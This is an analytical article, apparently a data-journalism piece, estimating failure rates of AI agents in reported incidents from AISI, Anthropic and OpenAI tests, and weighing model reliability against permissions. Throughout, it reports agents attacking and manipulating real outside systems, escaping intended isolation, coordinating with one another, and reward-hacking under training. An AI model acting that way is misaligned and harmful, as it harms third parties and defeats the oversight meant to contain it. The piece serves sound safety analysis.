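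The severity of the later discoveries also suggests that searching explains much of the growth. Anthropic eventually widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe or worse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe incident the company had seen. If models had been getting rapidly worse, some later cases should have been worse than the first.

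Even these searches have gaps. OpenAI did not preserve about 10% of the logs of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Both companies also have to use AI models to read so much text. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, found that such analysis often missed key details or was wrong.

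### Rates, where there is a denominator

AISI ran its test 122 times on seven models, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine runs that went wrong. The main disclosures give enough data to calculate rates only for this test and Anthropic's two searches.

| Source | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Runs or transcripts examined | Rate (95% interval) |
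|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, all seven models | 10 | 122 | 8% (4% to 15%) |
| Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 21% (10% to 36%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 | 3% (0.1% to 15%) |
| Other five models | 0 | 44 | 0% (0% to 8%) |
| Anthropic, July search | 6 | 141,006 | 4.3 per 100,000 (1.6 to 9.3) |
| Anthropic, wider search | 7 | about 481 million | 1.5 per 100 million (0.6 to 3.0) |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | unknown | none published | none |
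| OpenAI, Irregular's test | unknown | none published | none |
| OpenAI, 19 published cases | unknown | none published | none |
| Axios, tens of thousands of episodes | unknown | none published | none |

The intervals assume that runs are independent, but AISI's were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Sol's run also used something that another company's agent had left online. If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally likely to go wrong, a gap as large as 9 in 43 against 1 in 35 would arise only about 2% of the time if runs were independent, but more often if they influenced each other.

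Anthropic's two rates differ by a factor of about 2,900, almost entirely because they use different denominators. The wider search found no new incidents, and the seventh run was already known when that search began. The 481 million transcripts include many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, in which Claude had little opportunity to attack anyone. The smaller denominator is better but probably still too broad, because it includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the relevant runs are those in which it actually had access. If there were 1,000 such runs, the failure rate was 0.6%. If there were 100, the rate was 6%, close to the 8% AISI found in a test in which every agent had access. The gap between AISI's rate and Anthropic's 4.3 per 100,000 is therefore not evidence that Anthropic's tests were safer for a given level of access.

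A rate per hour would be useful too, because the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Calculating it would require the lengths of all the other runs.

The Hugging Face figures are a poor basis for a failure rate. If 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack, the share is 58%, but those agents were already in contact with one another, so this is closer to one failure involving many agents than to 700 failures. The 1,200 also excludes any agents in the same tests that never used the message board.

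### The case that models became less reliable

Of these disclosures, AISI's test comes closest to a fair comparison of models. Seven models attempted the same kind of challenge with the same open access to the internet, and one of them accounted for nine of the ten runs that went wrong. AISI had also allowed internet access when it tested earlier generations of models, but it had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people. If the permissions were the same in those earlier tests, the models are the obvious explanation for the change in behaviour.

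Anthropic's investigation strengthens this case. In July the company described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its prompts had told Claude it had no internet access and Claude treated the targets as simulated in its written reasoning. Anthropic later concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote. When researchers showed Mythos 5 individual results from its incident without the surrounding context, it judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, it had clearly treated only about 1% that way. Stronger hints that the systems were real barely changed its actions, although it mostly stopped when told so unambiguously. The open network let Mythos 5 reach real companies, but that doesn't explain why the model discounted the evidence that they were real.

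Training could have caused such behaviour. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist whom Forlini quotes, believes automated graders rewarded OpenAI's agents for successful cheating. Anthropic tested a similar idea by training a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that bad training can make a model less reliable on the same tasks, but it does not show that this happened to any released model.

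The evidence for a general decline in reliability is much weaker than the evidence against Mythos 5. Anthropic simulated part of that model's incident and ran the simulation with newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally become less common across its production models since the Claude 4 series. These results suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, and they fit the improvement from Sol to Astra in OpenAI's fixed-task tests. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the simulation is an imperfect guide to real behaviour.

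Single incidents can also make models look better than they are. In July, Anthropic noted that the newest of its three models had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. When researchers later reran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck.

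### The case that deployment changed

All these agents were already taking actions, so a shift from advice to action cannot explain the differences between them. Their access and the safeguards on them varied a good deal. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Anthropic's agents also ran without the usual filters, but had internet access by mistake. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in AISI's set-up attacked real targets.

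The same models would probably have done less harm under ordinary conditions. Anthropic tested its safeguards on the three incidents from its July report and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, its public model, would have blocked all three. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Dividing these incidents by customers' use of AI agents would combine failures from testing with exposure from ordinary use.

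The tests had also grown. Anthropic began its hacking evaluations in February 2025 with 40 challenges and has since added more, including some from outside partners. It now runs such evaluations many thousands of times, and they encourage models to persist and work around obstacles. More runs would produce more incidents even if the models had stayed the same.

Faulty instructions also contributed. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems were off limits. Ram Varadarajan, a security executive quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, argued that when safety depends entirely on the test environment, the vulnerability is in the environment rather than the model.

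This argument is strongest for Anthropic's incidents. It is weaker for AISI's, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. According to OpenAI, the prompt also named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. The argument is weakest for Hugging Face, because OpenAI had meant to isolate those agents and they escaped. A less capable model in the same environment might well have stayed inside because it could not find a way out.

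### What the social-media study adds

The disclosures mostly concern testing and training. The best evidence about ordinary use comes from Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who found that incidents reported on X rose 4.9-fold while posts on the subject rose 1.7-fold.

Most of those incidents barely met the study's threshold for evidence. The study's software collected 3.4 million posts, classified 183,420 of them as relevant and scored the evidence in each on a nine-point scale. Posts with a score of at least 5 counted, and 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. Only 30 scored 7 or more. If users learned to post clearer screenshots, many cases that would once have scored 4 would now score 5 and count. The share of relevant posts that qualified did rise, from 0.2% in the first month to 0.6% in the last.

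The comparison with general discussion is a reasonable check on public attention, but it does not measure exposure. Someone who goes from running one coding agent to ten has about ten times as many opportunities for something to go wrong, but may not post about AI any more often. The general posts also include complaints from people who only use chatbots, whereas many of the incidents involve agents that can change files or accounts. A viral incident can itself add to the general discussion, and dividing by the number of posts then removes part of the rise the study is meant to measure.

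Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, with a 95% interval of about 3.8 to 6.4 from chance alone. If attention accounts for a factor of 1.7, the remaining rise is about 2.9-fold, so failures became more common per task only if use of agents grew by less than that in about four months. The tool downloads that AISI counted grew by an average of 4.9-fold every four months between January 2025 and February 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use, and their growth may have slowed by the end of that period. But if use grew even two thirds as much as downloads, it would account for the rest of the rise. The study is good evidence that users are running into more of these failures, but weak evidence that agents fail more often.

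### What the evidence supports

AISI's figures suggest that the models and their permissions mattered mainly in combination, assuming that none of the agents in its test could have acted against outsiders on a sealed network.

| Share of runs with unsanctioned actions | Sealed network (assumed) | Open internet (observed) |
|---|---|---|
| Other five models | 0% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 0% | 21% |

Replacing the other five models with Mythos 5 adds 21 percentage points on the open internet but makes no difference on the sealed network. Opening the network adds 21 points for Mythos 5 but makes no observed difference for the other five models. Kitagawa's averaging would assign 10.5 points each to the model and the permissions, but that split is only a convention, because the actions required both. The assumption of a perfectly sealed network is also optimistic, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

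AISI similarly explains that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Permissions that were safe enough for a model with limited skills became dangerous with one that could create accounts, write malicious code and work for many hours. This can happen even if the newer model is no more likely to try to break rules, because an older model might have tried the same things and failed unnoticed. Companies should therefore review an agent's permissions whenever they change its model, even if the new model scores better on safety tests.

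The wave of disclosures after July mostly reflects a change in reporting. The high severity of the worst cases probably comes from more capable models with too much access or too little supervision. We do not yet know whether agents have become more or less likely to go wrong in a given run, because none of the disclosures gives both failures and exposure for two periods. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. If it publishes how many earlier runs had open internet access and how many of those went wrong, an analyst could compare that rate with the 10 in 122.
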